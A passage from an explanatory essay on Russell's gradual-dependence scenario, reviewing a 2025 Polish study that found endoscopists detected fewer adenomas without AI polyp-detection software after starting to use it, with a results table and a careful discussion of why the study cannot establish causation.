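Russell's scenario of growing dependence, in which people gradually lose the ability to do what machines do for them, also requires no agent. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, provides the most direct medical evidence. It compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced software for spotting polyps. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

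| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the software | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software | 734 | 25.3% |

When doctors worked without the software, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas was 6.0 percentage points lower than before they began using it regularly (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. They suggest that regular use of the software may have made doctors less focused when working without it.

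The study doesn't establish that the software was the cause. It had no comparison centres without the software, so other changes at the same time could have contributed. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. The researchers also didn't randomly assign patients to colonoscopy with or without the software, so the two later groups may have differed. Even with the software, the detection rate was lower than before the software was introduced, possibly because the later patients had fewer adenomas or because working conditions had worsened.

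Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may still have been able to recognise polyps but searched less carefully because they had got used to the software's prompts. That would be easier to reverse, though it could harm patients just as much in the meantime. Sebin and Karaman Sebin conclude that deskilling remains poorly quantified.

The result is therefore an early warning about the first stage of the dependence scenario, where people do worse without a tool they are used to. The later stages, where nobody can do the work or judge the tool's output, would take much longer. Without the software, the Polish doctors still found adenomas in more than a fifth of patients, and their centres could have gone back to working without it.
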